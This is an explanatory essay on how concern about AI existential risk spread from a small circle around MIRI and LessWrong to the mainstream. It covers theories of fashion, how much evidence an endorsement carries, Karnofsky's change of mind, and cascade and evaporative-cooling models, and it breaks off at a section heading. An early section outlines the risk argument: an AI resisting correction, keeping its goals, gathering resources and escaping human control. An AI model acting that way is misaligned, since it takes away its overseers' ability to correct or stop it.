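# How AI risk became a popular position, and what that did to the meaning of endorsing it

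## What counts as endorsing AI risk, and what fashion means

AI risk is the claim that advanced artificial intelligence could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. In the 2000s and early 2010s, few people outside a small circle of researchers, philosophers and internet writers took it seriously. By late 2026, US senators, pop singers and church groups were discussing it. Some people may now endorse the claim mainly because others do, so its spread started a dispute about how much weight the new agreement deserves. People who dismiss AI risk may also be following others, since dismissal is the expected position in some circles.

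An endorsement is a public act of support for a claim, such as a signature, a speech, a post or a vote. It may not match what the person privately believes, because people sign statements they half believe and keep quiet for years about things they are sure of.

Four groups appear throughout this history. LessWrong is an internet forum that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009 for people who want to reason better. Its members, who call themselves rationalists, argued about AI risk long before newspapers did. Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to work out where money and effort do the most good, many of whom came to rank AI risk near the top of their priorities. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, is a research nonprofit that Yudkowsky helped found in 2000 under another name. The frontier labs are the companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google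 DeepMind, that train the most capable AI models.

### The argument, and the worries it leaves out

The argument for AI risk runs roughly like this. Companies are trying to build systems more capable than people at nearly every mental task. Nobody yet knows how to give such a system exactly the goals its makers intend, and a goal that is slightly wrong can have terrible results, as King Midas found when his food turned to gold. Whatever its final goal, a system will achieve more of it by staying switched on, keeping the goal unchanged and gathering resources, so it will tend to resist correction. If it also plans and persuades far better than people do, perhaps because AI has begun to improve AI, then the people who notice the mistake will not be able to undo it. They will have lost control, and possibly their lives. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against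 AI Existential Risk*, set out the reasoning in five steps much like these. (Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the subject.)

The evidence for these steps is uneven, with the most direct support for the step about goals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review chaired by the leading computer scientist Yoshua Bengio with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, concluded that researchers cannot yet reliably train AI systems to behave as intended. A developer may train a model to predict the next word when the real aim is an accurate and helpful product, and the two aims only partly coincide. Safeguards sometimes fail when a user writes in a language that was rare in the training data. The step to loss of control is more conjectural. The report defines this as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no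 clear way to regain it, and judged that the systems it reviewed lacked the necessary abilities. Experts disagree widely about the odds. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, noted in its summary of the report that some experts call the outcome implausible. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute objects to another part of the argument, because she does not believe that a superintelligent system would be indifferent to human values.

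Someone can think AI is enormously important, even frightening, without accepting any of this. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sorts expert opinion into three camps. The first expects people to lose control of superintelligent AI, which is AI risk proper. The second expects the first country or company to build such a system to keep control of it and dominate everyone else. The third expects AI to take over much human work without overturning the economy or ending civilisation. A general who warns that whoever wins the AI race will rule the world sounds alarmed, but is assuming that the winner will be able to control its AI.

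Fear of mass unemployment or anger at biased hiring software therefore does not count as endorsing AI risk. Misuse is harder to classify. Most of it (scams, fake images, hacking) does not threaten human extinction, but Swoboda and colleagues describe two routes by which AI might end humanity, and in one of them somebody uses AI to design a pathogen or a chemical weapon. That could happen without a superhuman system or an AI with mistaken goals. A statement that mentions only "extinction from AI" covers both routes, so readers can't tell from a signature which one the signer has in mind.

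The words people use are a rough guide at best to which AI risk they mean. Schneier and Sanders (2023), in *AI Risks*, an essay hostile to the people they call doomsayers, observed that those who fear extinction talk about safety, campaigners against discriminatory algorithms talk about ethics or integrity, and those worried about China or terrorism talk about security. But Swoboda and colleagues found that people on both sides blur the terms. Bengio has used "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" as if they were synonyms, and the critic Aidan Gomez has run "existential threats" together with "long-term risks". Someone who says only "I'm worried about AI" has not endorsed any particular claim about its risks.

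### Reasoning, deference and fashion

Suppose three people sign the same open letter about AI risk.

Ruth, a retired actuary, spent a month studying the argument for AI risk. She thinks the part about AI rapidly improving itself is weak, but decided that the rest holds up without it. If somebody showed her a reliable way to set an AI system's goals, she would withdraw her endorsement. Her endorsement is reasoned, meaning that it depends on her own assessment of the arguments and would change if they failed.

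Owen, a pharmacist, has not read the argument for AI risk and doubts he could judge it. He signed because several researchers whose competence he trusts had signed, and he would withdraw his signature if they changed their minds. He is deferring to them, much as his customers defer to him about drug interactions.

Bianca's endorsement is a fashionable one. She hosts a podcast, and she posted in support of the letter because the guests she wanted to book had all signed it and everyone was talking about it that week. If the same people began to find it embarrassing, she would quietly delete her post, whatever the researchers thought by then.

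The three signatures on the letter look equivalent. The signers differ in what would make them withdraw their signatures, but a reader cannot learn this from the letter.

Deference is easy to mistake for fashion, because in both cases one person follows others. Philosophers have tried to specify when following is reasonable. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) takes up Christoph Jäger's definition, under which someone is an authority for Owen on a subject if Owen correctly believes that this person is much better placed than he is to find the truth about it, and is able and prepared to help him do so. Owen can be wrong about either condition. A researcher who knows how to build neural networks may have no special insight into how a superhuman system would behave. A researcher with shares in an AI company may have that insight but also a financial reason to slant what they tell him. Bianca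 never asked whether her guests were in a position to know, so they may not meet the definition.

How far Owen defers also matters. The philosophers Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski distinguish between treating an expert's word as one more piece of evidence and letting it replace one's own reasoning. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) borrows this distinction to study how teams of AI models handle expertise. If Owen lets an expert's word replace his reasoning, the only judgment of his own behind his signature is his choice of whom to trust.

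Real endorsers rarely fit a single type as neatly as these three. Ruth could check the logic of the argument, but she had to rely on specialists for the current state of AI training. People's reasons for believing the argument can also differ from their reasons for endorsing it when they did. A professor may have worked through the argument in 2012 but said nothing until 2023, when enough respectable colleagues had spoken to make it safe (a respectability cascade). In that case, the professor's belief came from reasoning, and fashion explains only the timing of the endorsement.

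### Two theories of fashion

"Fashion" here means "an unplanned process of recurrent change" that takes place in public against a background of order, not just popularity. Aspers and Godart (2013) settled on this definition in *Sociology of Fashion* after reviewing a century of research. They prefer to speak of innovation, rather than fashion, when some standard independent of taste can show that the new thing is better than the old. Two sociologists supply the main explanations of what drives fashion.

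The German sociologist Georg Simmel traced fashion to two opposed wishes, to belong and to stand apart. In *Fashion* (1904) he described how people of lower standing copy the dress and manners of those above them. Once the copying succeeds, the style no longer marks anyone out, so the upper group drops it and adopts something new. The merits of the style have little to do with this, since nobody can give a practical reason why trousers should be wide one year and narrow another. Simmel thought that religious faith, scientific interests and even socialism could become fashions too, but only when people took them up without the deeper motives that had produced them. He found the rule of fashion in such matters "unendurable".

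Herbert Blumer, an American sociologist who observed the clothing industry in the 1960s, thought this got the order of events wrong. He wrote in 1969 that people follow fashion out of "a wish to be in fashion, to be abreast of what has good standing". Many styles compete at any time. Buyers and designers develop similar tastes through contact with one another and settle on the few styles that suit the moment, a process Blumer called collective selection. Oregon State University's *Collective Selection*, a teaching text, gives the example of the midi-skirt, which women saw everywhere in the early 1970s but mostly didn't buy because it clashed with the social values of the time. Aspers and Godart report that later studies also found styles spreading sideways between classes and upwards from the bottom, which doesn't fit Simmel's account well.

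Both theories began as explanations of fashion in clothing. Blumer listed medicine, business management, philosophy and political doctrine among the fields that fashion affects, but Aspers and Godart found few studies of fashion outside clothing, so applying the theories to an idea is partly extrapolation.

If Simmel is right, an idea such as AI risk should spread from people of high standing to people of lower standing, and its phrases and slogans should spread more readily than its reasoning because they are easier to copy. When the idea becomes common, its early holders should lose enthusiasm for it without any new evidence, or move to a version that newcomers have not yet picked up, perhaps a more technical worry or a more extreme forecast. Simmel also expected some people to refuse a fashion conspicuously, which he regarded as imitation "under an inverse sign". Someone who scoffs at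 AI risk because everybody else at dinner believes in it is responding to the group's opinion, as the believers are.

Blumer's theory predicts a different pattern, in which worries about AI compete and the one that fits the mood of the year becomes popular in several social groups at about the same time. Famous backers could not keep an idea popular once it felt out of date. An idea could also decline without the elite abandoning it, because interest would move to whatever felt current next.

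Blumer's pattern is the harder of the two to tell apart from learning. When a company releases a startling new AI system, the public mood shifts, but the system is also evidence about how fast the technology is moving. Endorsements would jump the following month whether people were catching the mood or updating their beliefs. If early supporters retreat when only the size of the crowd has changed, that is stronger evidence of fashion. Even then, they may be leaving because they think newcomers have blurred the message, not because the position has become popular.

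Fashion cycles tend to appear where options differ little in quality and nothing in objective reality anchors people's valuations, according to work by Ezra Zuckerman that Aspers and Godart review. AI risk fits that description only in part. Whether advanced AI would escape human control has a true answer, unlike the question of how wide trousers should be. But nobody can check the answer yet, and until someone can, social cues can have a large influence on what people believe.

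### What a signature is worth

The grounds for an endorsement matter because people who cannot judge the arguments use endorsements as evidence. A legislator who has only an afternoon for AI will look at who signed a statement rather than work through the problem of specifying goals. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) treated deciding which of two rival experts to believe as a pressing practical problem for laypeople.

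A little arithmetic shows what is at stake. An endorsement counts as evidence for a claim to the extent that the person was likelier to give it if the claim is true than if it is false. In odds form,

new odds = old odds × (chance of signing if true ÷ chance of signing if false).

Suppose Ruth would sign with probability 0.6 if AI risk were real and 0.2 if it were not. Her signature is then three times as likely if the risk is real, so a legislator who started at odds of 1 to 9, a 10% chance, should move to 3 to 9, or 25%. Bianca would sign half the time either way, so her ratio is 1 and her signature should not change the legislator's estimate. These numbers are invented, but the two signatures do differ in how much evidence they provide, and a count of names leaves out that difference.

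Owen falls somewhere between them. If the legislator has already taken account of the researchers he follows, she seems to learn nothing new from his name. For this sort of reason, Goldman warned novices against simply counting heads. David Coady agreed in *When experts disagree* (2006) that this is often a bad idea, but denied that followers' opinions are always worthless as extra evidence. Coady has a point, because Owen chose whom to trust, and if he chose carefully, his choice gives her some information.

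The arithmetic measures how much an endorsement should change someone's belief, not whether AI risk is real. Many people quit smoking because it had become unfashionable, but cigarettes still cause cancer. Rejecting a belief because of where it came from is known as the genetic fallacy. If the legislator was concerned only because of a long list of names, and she learns that most of the signers were like Bianca, she should go back to roughly the 10% she started from rather than drop to zero.

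Critics of AI risk sometimes overlook this point. One argument, as Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct it, is that talking about AI risk increases hype and investment, gives technology executives more influence, and so draws attention away from the damage AI already does. That could be true even if AI risk is real. Schneier and Sanders tie the doomsayers to effective altruism, cryptocurrency money and Elon Musk's views on reproduction, none of which bears on whether people could control a superhuman machine. They also cite the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who expects the dangers to arrive gradually enough for people to change course, and his view does bear on that question. People who warn about AI make the same mistake as these critics when they attribute every sceptic's views to a salary from the industry.

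Calling AI risk a fashion can mean prejudging whether it is well founded. Simmel remarked that people do not call something new and suddenly widespread a fashion if they are convinced that it will last and that there are good grounds for it. Anyone who uses the word for AI risk in that everyday sense has already decided that the grounds are poor, and still needs to argue for that.

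## 2000 to 2016: from a small circle to famous names

### The early circle

MIRI opened as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence when Yudkowsky was 20. He had attended neither high school nor university. At first he wanted to build superhuman AI as soon as possible, because he assumed that anything so intelligent would also be good. Within a few years he decided that a machine would have whatever goals its makers managed to give it, and that nobody knew how to give it good ones. He called an AI with good goals "Friendly", and the institute set out to learn how to build one.

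Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher at Oxford, came to similar conclusions. In a 2002 paper he listed a badly programmed superintelligence among the threats to humanity's survival, and in 2005 he founded an institute at Oxford to study them. He and Yudkowsky shared many readers, since Yudkowsky became known through his posts on Overcoming Bias, a blog that Bostrom's institute sponsored, before he started LessWrong.

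The audience was small. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who became the community's best-known writer after Yudkowsky, ran LessWrong's early reader surveys, which got 166 responses in 2009 and about 1,100 in 2011. Roughly nine in ten respondents were men, and their average age was about 27. When Alexander asked in 2011 and 2012 which disaster was most likely to wipe out most of humanity before 2100, most respondents didn't choose AI, and more chose an engineered pandemic than AI.

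The institute was small too. Much of what outsiders know about it in these years comes from Holden Karnofsky, who in 2007 co-founded GiveWell, a group that searches for the charities that do the most good per dollar. In his long 2012 critique, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky reported that its 2009 budget was $541,080 and that it lost $118,803 to theft that year, more than a fifth of that sum. When Karnofsky (2011) interviewed the staff, one of their projects was a panel of experts to make sense of the research on subjects such as diet. In October 2013 he asked again who was doing what. Yudkowsky said he would next write up the field's unsolved problems quickly, and that the first version might go on Facebook, according to notes from Open Philanthropy (2013), the grant-making organisation that grew out of GiveWell.

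People who held the view mainly risked ridicule. Writing for GiveWell (2010), Karnofsky called it a shame that many people "laugh off" discussion of AI's enormous risks. Yudkowsky had no academic post to lose, and Bostrom worked in a discipline where strange questions are acceptable, but a computer scientist was in a more awkward position. Moshe Looks, who worked on general AI at Google, evidently expected his colleagues to find it embarrassing to admit that Yudkowsky was right. In an exchange published by GiveWell (2011), Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype and an early donor to the institute, said Looks had told a conference in Oxford that AI developers should listen to Yudkowsky "even if it's annoying to admit that he's right".

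### Karnofsky's objections

People from the circle that later became effective altruism told Karnofsky about AI risk in 2007. He found the idea fascinating and accepted that a powerful AI would not necessarily share human values, but he doubted the institute. In his 2012 critique, he explained why GiveWell would not recommend the institute to donors. He posted the critique only on LessWrong because he believed that everyone interested would see it there.

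Karnofsky made three objections to the institute's reasoning. One was that its own plan looked extremely dangerous. Even if the staff built a superhuman AI, wrote an argument they considered airtight that its goals were good, and had 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people check the argument, he put the chance of catastrophe above 90% once they switched the machine on. He reasoned that complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way. He quoted a LessWrong commenter, Wei Dai, who pointed out that cryptographers keep finding mistakes in security proofs, even after decades of practice.

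His best-known objection turned on the difference between a tool and an agent. Google Maps calculates which route scores best and shows it to the driver, who can ignore it. An agent would do the same calculation and then carry out the answer. Karnofsky expected advanced AI to work like Google Maps by default, since practically all software did, and he thought that a tool of this kind would have no reason to deceive anyone. He complained that the institute simply assumed its future AI would be an agent. (Someone who follows a plan too complicated to check is taking a gamble as well, so the distinction offers less protection than it first seems to.)

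He also thought the institute's story depended on a sudden jump from specialised programs to a machine better than people at everything. If specialised programs kept improving gradually, they might change the world so much that theories from 2012 would be useless by the time anyone needed them. He compared the work to designing Facebook before anyone was using the internet.

The rest of the critique concerned the organisation. Karnofsky's complaint that matters most for what happened later was that a group making such enormous claims should have attracted more impressive endorsements if it had argued them well. Its supporters pointed him to the investor Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. But he could find no public statement in which either agreed with the institute's specific views, and he suspected from their talks at its conferences that they disagreed. They may have supported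 the institute because they liked ambitious technology.

Whatever its faults, the early circle did not punish a critic who argued carefully. The institute's executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, read a draft and generally agreed that the complaints were either correct or that the institute had not clearly answered them in writing. LessWrong's readers voted the critique up until it was one of the most popular posts on the site.

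### Who joins an unpopular cause

In 2005, nobody gained respect by saying that AI might kill everyone. Someone like Bianca, the podcaster who endorses whatever her guests endorse, would have avoided the position. People who held it despite the ridicule probably had some motive other than status, which is the best reason to think that early supporters reasoned more carefully than later ones.

But willingness to sacrifice for a belief is only evidence of sincerity, and sincere people are often wrong. Members of doomsday cults sacrifice far more for their beliefs than the early rationalists did. The comparison occurred to outsiders. Aaronson writes in *Book Review* that one question the journalist Tom Chivers set out to answer in a book on the rationalists was whether they were "just an unusually nerdy doomsday cult".

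Some people also mind unpopularity less than others, and a contrarian who enjoys disagreeing with the majority may even like it. Karnofsky admired how highly people around the institute valued being right over being conventional or polite. That describes a careful reasoner, but most contrarians would describe themselves the same way. Outsiders will find it hard to tell the two apart until they see whether the person agrees with the majority when it is right.

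The early supporters largely belonged to one social network, and ridicule from strangers matters less to someone whose friends all hold the same view. Karnofsky remembered meeting Michael Vassar and Carl Shulman, who made the case for AI risk to him and pointed him to a paper by Bostrom. They and their friends read the same blogs. Inside such a group, taking AI risk seriously could raise a person's standing. The thousand or so people who answered a LessWrong survey had mostly learned the argument from the same few writers, so their agreement was much weaker evidence than agreement among a thousand people who had worked it out separately.

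A small following did not guarantee good arguments either. The supporters Karnofsky met mostly told him that the institute's goal was so important that even an infinitesimal chance of success would justify a donation. Yudkowsky himself rejected this reasoning, by which a donor should give to anyone who promises something large enough. These supporters may not have been typical, since Karnofsky heard mainly from people who wanted GiveWell to back the institute. Still, followers can evidently reason worse than their leaders even in a small movement, which complicates the claim that popularity spoils a movement's thinking.

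Ridicule kept away critics as well as status seekers. Experts who thought the idea silly did not take the time to refute it in detail. After twelve years, the institute had published almost nothing on the question of tools and agents, perhaps because few people whose opinion it needed had pressed it to. Karnofsky thought its staff made this worse by seeking out people who shared their preconceptions and attributing disagreement to other people's inferior rationality.

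### The famous names, 2014 to 2016

AI itself had begun to improve quickly. In 2012 a neural network, a program that learns from examples rather than following hand-written rules, won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. In December 2013 DeepMind, a London start-up, described a program that had learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen. Google bought the company a month later. DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg had called AI his number one risk for the century in a 2011 interview on LessWrong.

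In May 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking published a newspaper article with Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, and two other physicists. They wrote that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. In June the entrepreneur Elon Musk said on television that he had invested in DeepMind partly to keep an eye on a technology that might prove dangerous. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared in July. It was a dense book from a university press that set out the whole argument for AI risk, and it became a bestseller. Musk recommended it on Twitter in August and added that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In October he compared building AI to summoning a demon, and in December Hawking told the BBC that full AI could end the human race. Bill Gates said on Reddit in January 2015 that he agreed with Musk and did not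 understand why some people were unconcerned.

That same month the Future of Life Institute, which was less than a year old, brought AI researchers together with Bostrom, Musk and others for a private conference in Puerto Rico. In an open letter that followed, the signers called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". They included leading researchers who had shown no fear of extinction, such as Yann LeCun, the head of Facebook's AI laboratory. Many newspapers reported the letter as a warning of doom because Hawking and Musk had signed it. The letter did not mention extinction or a permanent loss of control, so signing it was not an endorsement of AI risk. A few days later Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research.

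Sceptics replied that Hawking, Musk and Gates did not work on AI. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In May 2015 Scott Alexander answered with a blog post, "AI Researchers on AI Risk". He recalled that around 2007 people had told him to come back when anyone besides internet cranks believed in AI risk. Once famous people did, he wrote, sceptics asked for real experts instead. He listed and quoted prominent researchers who had expressed concern, among them Russell, Legg and Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks.

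Alexander's list refuted the claim that no expert was worried, but it could not show what share of experts were, because he had looked for the worried ones. He also argued that the sceptics and the believers were closer than they sounded. In his account, both thought that a few bright people should start work on the problem and that nobody should panic or ban AI research, but the believers stressed the first point and the sceptics the second. If he was right, a researcher could agree with the believers in 2015 without committing to much.

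In February 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In May he emailed Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. In December the two of them and a group of researchers announced OpenAI, a non-profit laboratory. Donors pledged $1 billion, more than 1,800 times the Singularity Institute's budget in 2009, though they eventually paid only part of it. The founders hoped to share their work widely. Alexander objected within days that if advanced AI was as dangerous as Musk said, giving everyone access to it was a strange way to make it safe. Musk and Altman had started OpenAI because they accepted that AI might be catastrophic, but many of the people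 who had believed this longest thought the plan would make things worse.

### Why Karnofsky changed his mind

Karnofsky's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, published by Open Philanthropy in 2016, is the fullest record of how these events changed one person's opinion.

Karnofsky's scepticism had depended less on his arguments about tools and agents than on the silence of experts. He had assumed that any topic as important as AI risk would have a community of qualified people who understood it. Since those people did not endorse the institute, he reasoned that they probably had strong counterarguments that they had not bothered to publish. The tool idea was his best guess at those counterarguments. He was deferring, much as Owen the pharmacist did, but to an opinion he had inferred from silence.

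Experts' silence counts against a claim only if they would be more likely to speak up if the claim were true. Experts who have never examined the claim will say nothing whether or not it is true. After Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked in AI, he began to suspect that experts had not examined the claims about AI risk. His friends' colleagues seemed uninterested in the subject, or reluctant to discuss it for fear of appearing unserious, and they did not necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing it.

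Karnofsky had skimmed *Superintelligence* before publication and thought its message very similar to what MIRI had been saying for years without much success, though clearer and more careful. He would have strongly predicted that AI researchers would ignore it or pan it, but it got a good deal of praise. Russell agreed that there was a real problem in aligning a machine's goals with human values. Karnofsky did not find the critics' arguments compelling, and none of the AI researchers among them used his point about tools. He gathered from friends in the field that many of Bostrom's points were new to their colleagues. Reports from the Puerto Rico conference convinced him that the experts had no hidden refutation, because no established field studied the question.

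His second reason was progress in AI. DeepMind's Atari player had learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and training strengthens whatever earns a higher score. Karnofsky came to think that this method might make an agent easier to build than a tool. He had also assumed that programmers would be able to see how an advanced system reached its answers, but neural networks made that look much harder. He also gave two more personal reasons. MIRI had become better run, and he had come to think more highly of effective altruists and therefore of arguments associated with them.

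Karnofsky changed his mind because of other people's reactions, above all the critics' failure to raise the strong objection he had expected from them. He was not just following fashion, since he had waited to hear the other side's best argument. He also worried that the new attention might have made further donations less useful, so he counted the cause's popularity against it. In *Three Key Issues I’ve Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) admitted that he was not certain he had been right to change his mind and still sympathized with people who held his old views.

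His case is weaker on independence. By his own account, his opinions of AI risk, effective altruists and speculative projects in general had reinforced one another, and much of what he knew about AI researchers came from friends. Prestige also seems to have still influenced him. In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 and roughly ten times as much to a new centre under Russell at Berkeley. Some of MIRI's admirers complained that he was still paying for credentials after conceding that the people without them had been right first. The larger grant also had an ordinary explanation, since Russell's centre could train doctoral students and MIRI could not.

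### Respectability cascades and thresholds

In a 2019 blog post, Alexander proposed a general account of how stigmatised views become acceptable. He repeated it two years later in *The Rise And Fall Of Online Culture Wars*, on his current blog, Astral Codex Ten. At first, a fair number of people hold a view that respectable people cannot voice. The first to say it openly are disreputable enough not to mind being cast out. Everyone attacks them, but they survive. Slightly more respectable people notice this and speak up, which makes it safer for people a little more respectable than them, and so on until anyone can voice the view with only a minor stigma. Alexander thought that atheism and gay rights had both spread this way.

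The process can also run backwards. In *Give Up Seventy Percent Of The Way Through The Hyperstitious Slur Cascade*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander described how an innocent word becomes offensive. A few people avoid the word, so using it starts to look like a statement, so more people avoid it, until only those who want to offend still use it. Alexander wrote that he usually stops using the word when the change is about 70% complete. An opinion could become disreputable by the same steps and lose supporters without anyone refuting it.

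Alexander's 70% is what the American sociologist Mark Granovetter called a threshold. "Threshold Models of Collective Behavior" (1978) defines a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must act before that person will. Granovetter's main example was a riot in a crowd of 100 people, with one person at each threshold from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window unprompted, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Two rioters are enough for the person with threshold 2, and the riot grows until all 100 have joined.

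If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the first window still breaks, but nobody is willing to be the second rioter, so the riot ends with one person. The two crowds are almost identical, with average thresholds of 49.5 and 49.51. Yet a reporter would describe the first as a mob and the second as peaceful citizens with one troublemaker.

The size of a movement therefore says little about the spread of private opinion. If 100 researchers sign a statement one year when only one had signed a similar statement the year before, it's natural to suppose that 99 people have changed their minds. It may be that one cautious person became slightly less cautious. And if only one researcher has signed, the other 99 may be nearly as convinced as people in a field where everybody has. (When people who have hidden a view suddenly learn how many others share it, the result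 is a preference cascade.)

Unlike the riot, where every participant counts equally, a respectability cascade also depends on who has already joined. A professor may speak up after seeing just one other professor do so, but not after seeing 10,000 anonymous commenters do so. Bostrom could have been important to this process because a physicist or a billionaire could cite an Oxford philosopher with a book from a university press without embarrassment. Yudkowsky had made much the same argument for years, but most of them could not have cited him as comfortably.

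### How well the cascade fits

The order of events roughly fits. A self-taught writer came first, then an Oxford philosopher, then a world-famous physicist and two of the best-known businessmen alive, and then a broad group of AI researchers, who signed a milder statement. Some of the speakers were also visibly linked, since Musk recommended Bostrom's book and Gates named Musk. At least some people held the view before it was safe to do so. Legg did, and Musk had invested in DeepMind before he said much in public about AI's dangers.

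Several facts fit this account less well. Hawking and Musk both spoke before *Superintelligence* came out, so the book cannot have first emboldened them, although Bostrom had been publishing on the subject for over a decade. Respectable people had also spoken much earlier. Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, said in 1951 that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. In 2000 Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, warned in *Wired* magazine that intelligent machines might displace humanity. Many people read Joy's article, but hardly anyone of his rank followed him. Granovetter's model allows for such false starts, but it is hard to test because it allows for almost any outcome when nobody has measured the thresholds.

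A more basic difficulty is that a cascade releases opinions people already hold. Karnofsky's friends said that some researchers avoided the subject for fear of looking unserious, as the theory requires. But they also said that many of Bostrom's points were new to their colleagues. Those colleagues had no hidden belief to reveal, so if they became concerned after 2014, it was because they had learned something.

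They may have come to this view because the technology improved. Between 2012 and 2016 computers became far better at recognising images, taught themselves to play video games and, in March 2016, beat one of the world's best Go players, years before many experts had expected it. Someone who had thought superhuman AI was centuries away had good reason to reconsider. If this explanation is right, people changed their minds at about the same time because they saw the same results.

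Technical progress doesn't fully explain the growing concern about AI risk, because the people closest to that progress weren't consistently the first or the most concerned. DeepMind's founders were concerned early, and Russell has said that he was lecturing on the subject by 2013. But Ng, who was as close to the new methods as anyone, scoffed, and the strongest statements came from a physicist and two businessmen with no special knowledge of neural networks. Better image recognition is also a reason to expect powerful AI sooner, but does little by itself to show that such AI would have the wrong goals. Karnofsky was unusual in explaining how a particular technique had changed his view of one step in the argument, and even he ranked its influence below that of the book's reception.

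The two explanations can also work together. In Granovetter's second crowd, the riot stops at one person. If some news made everyone but the instigator slightly bolder, lowering each of their thresholds by 1, two people would follow the first, and then the rest of the crowd would join in. Progress in deep learning could have had this effect on AI risk by making anyone who raised the subject sound a little less foolish than Joy had in 2000. The news would then be a real cause of the change, but the number of new voices would make the evidence look much stronger than it was.

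If early supporters had partly enjoyed AI risk as a mark of distinction, as Simmel would have expected, some should have lost interest once famous people shared the concern. In December 2016 the Bayesian Investor Blog (2016) reported something of the kind. Donations to MIRI from its usual sources had stagnated, although it had received a grant from Open Philanthropy that it probably could not have won while mainstream researchers thought its concerns too far-fetched to discuss. The blogger suspected that donors had given more when they could see two tribes, people who cared about AI risk and people who promoted AI, and had lost energy as the line between them blurred.

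This was one observer's guess, and the same post offers a more ordinary explanation: a lot of money was now going to other organisations working on AI safety. Donors may also have decided that MIRI needed them less now that it had a large backer. Not all private donors had lost interest. In a newsletter from the Future of Life Institute (2016), MIRI announced a gift of $300,000, its second-largest single donation up to then.

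## 2007 to 2022: the argument that popularity dilutes a movement

Rationalists and effective altruists worried about becoming popular long before they did. From 2007 onwards, they wrote essays about how groups go wrong when they grow, lose members or try to please outsiders. Few of these essays were specifically about AI risk, but together they contain most of an argument that people now apply to it. The argument is that as a movement becomes popular, its reasoning gets worse and outsiders stop taking it seriously.

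### The argument in five steps

1. Ridicule kept most people away from AI risk in its early years, so those who supported it anyway were unusually careful reasoners.
2. Popularity removes the ridicule, which makes joining cheap.
3. The people who join once it is cheap reason less carefully, on average, than the early supporters.
4. The public and officials judge the claim by its most visible supporters, many of whom are now newcomers.
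5. The message therefore becomes vaguer or sillier, and the claim loses credibility whether or not it is true.

The argument's premises are all empirical claims. The safest is that popularity makes joining easier, though even that could be wrong, because if AI risk became identified with one political party, members of the other would find it harder to support than before. The claim about early supporters is less certain, since a taste for contrarian views or a circle of like-minded friends could also have kept someone committed despite the ridicule.

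Newcomers don't necessarily lower the average quality of a movement's supporters just because joining has become easier. Ridicule deters cautious people as well as careless ones, and a professor who was convinced in 2012 but kept quiet until 2023 would raise the average by joining. The effect on the average depends on who had been staying away.

The conclusion also conflates a decline in a movement's average reasoning with a loss of precision in its message. Either kind of dilution can happen without the other. Newcomers can lower the average by repeating a precise statement that they could not defend, and careful people can sign something vague, as many AI researchers did with the mild open letter of January 2015.

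### When the moderates leave

The oldest of the essays is about groups that lose members. In *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2007) asked why some cults become more fanatical after a prophecy fails, such as when a promised flying saucer doesn't land. The usual answer was cognitive dissonance, in which members who have given away their property cannot bear to admit they were wrong, so they believe more strongly. Yudkowsky suggested that the membership might change instead. Physicists can cool a gas by letting the fastest atoms escape from a trap, which lowers the average speed of the rest. Similarly, the members who already had doubts leave the cult first, which makes the remaining group more fanatical on average.

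Suppose five members are 50%, 80%, 90%, 95% and 95% sure of the doctrine. Their average is 82%. If the least certain member leaves, the average rises to 90%, although nobody has changed their mind. The remaining four then hear fewer objections, so they may well become more certain.

Yudkowsky's examples were anecdotes. When followers of the novelist Ayn Rand learned of her affair with her deputy, Nathaniel Branden, many left with him, and those who stayed were reportedly more devoted to her than the original group had been. On a mailing list Yudkowsky belonged to, a few social democrats drove away most of the libertarians with insults, and the list's politics shifted sharply to the left. He also drew on *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 study of a flying-saucer cult. In 2025 Thomas Kelly, working from newly opened archives, concluded that, contrary to the study, the cult had broken up and its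 leader had recanted. The mechanism doesn't depend on that case. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Evaporative cooling of group beliefs current example* credited the political theorist Russell Hardin with proposing it before Yudkowsky.

Evaporative cooling is nearly the opposite of dilution, because the group gets worse by shrinking. But a growing movement can suffer from both at once if its newcomers annoy the moderates enough to drive them out.

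Yudkowsky advised groups to wait until well after an expulsion seemed justified before expelling anyone, because once the worst dissenter has gone, the next, milder one looks like the extremist. But he also agreed in part with the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who believed that a science makes real progress only after its members stop trying to be understood by outsiders. In a footnote, Yudkowsky added that a technical mailing list must be willing to exclude even kind people who don't know the subject. He admitted that his theory of moderation might not have worked well for him in practice.

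### Careful people who soften the message

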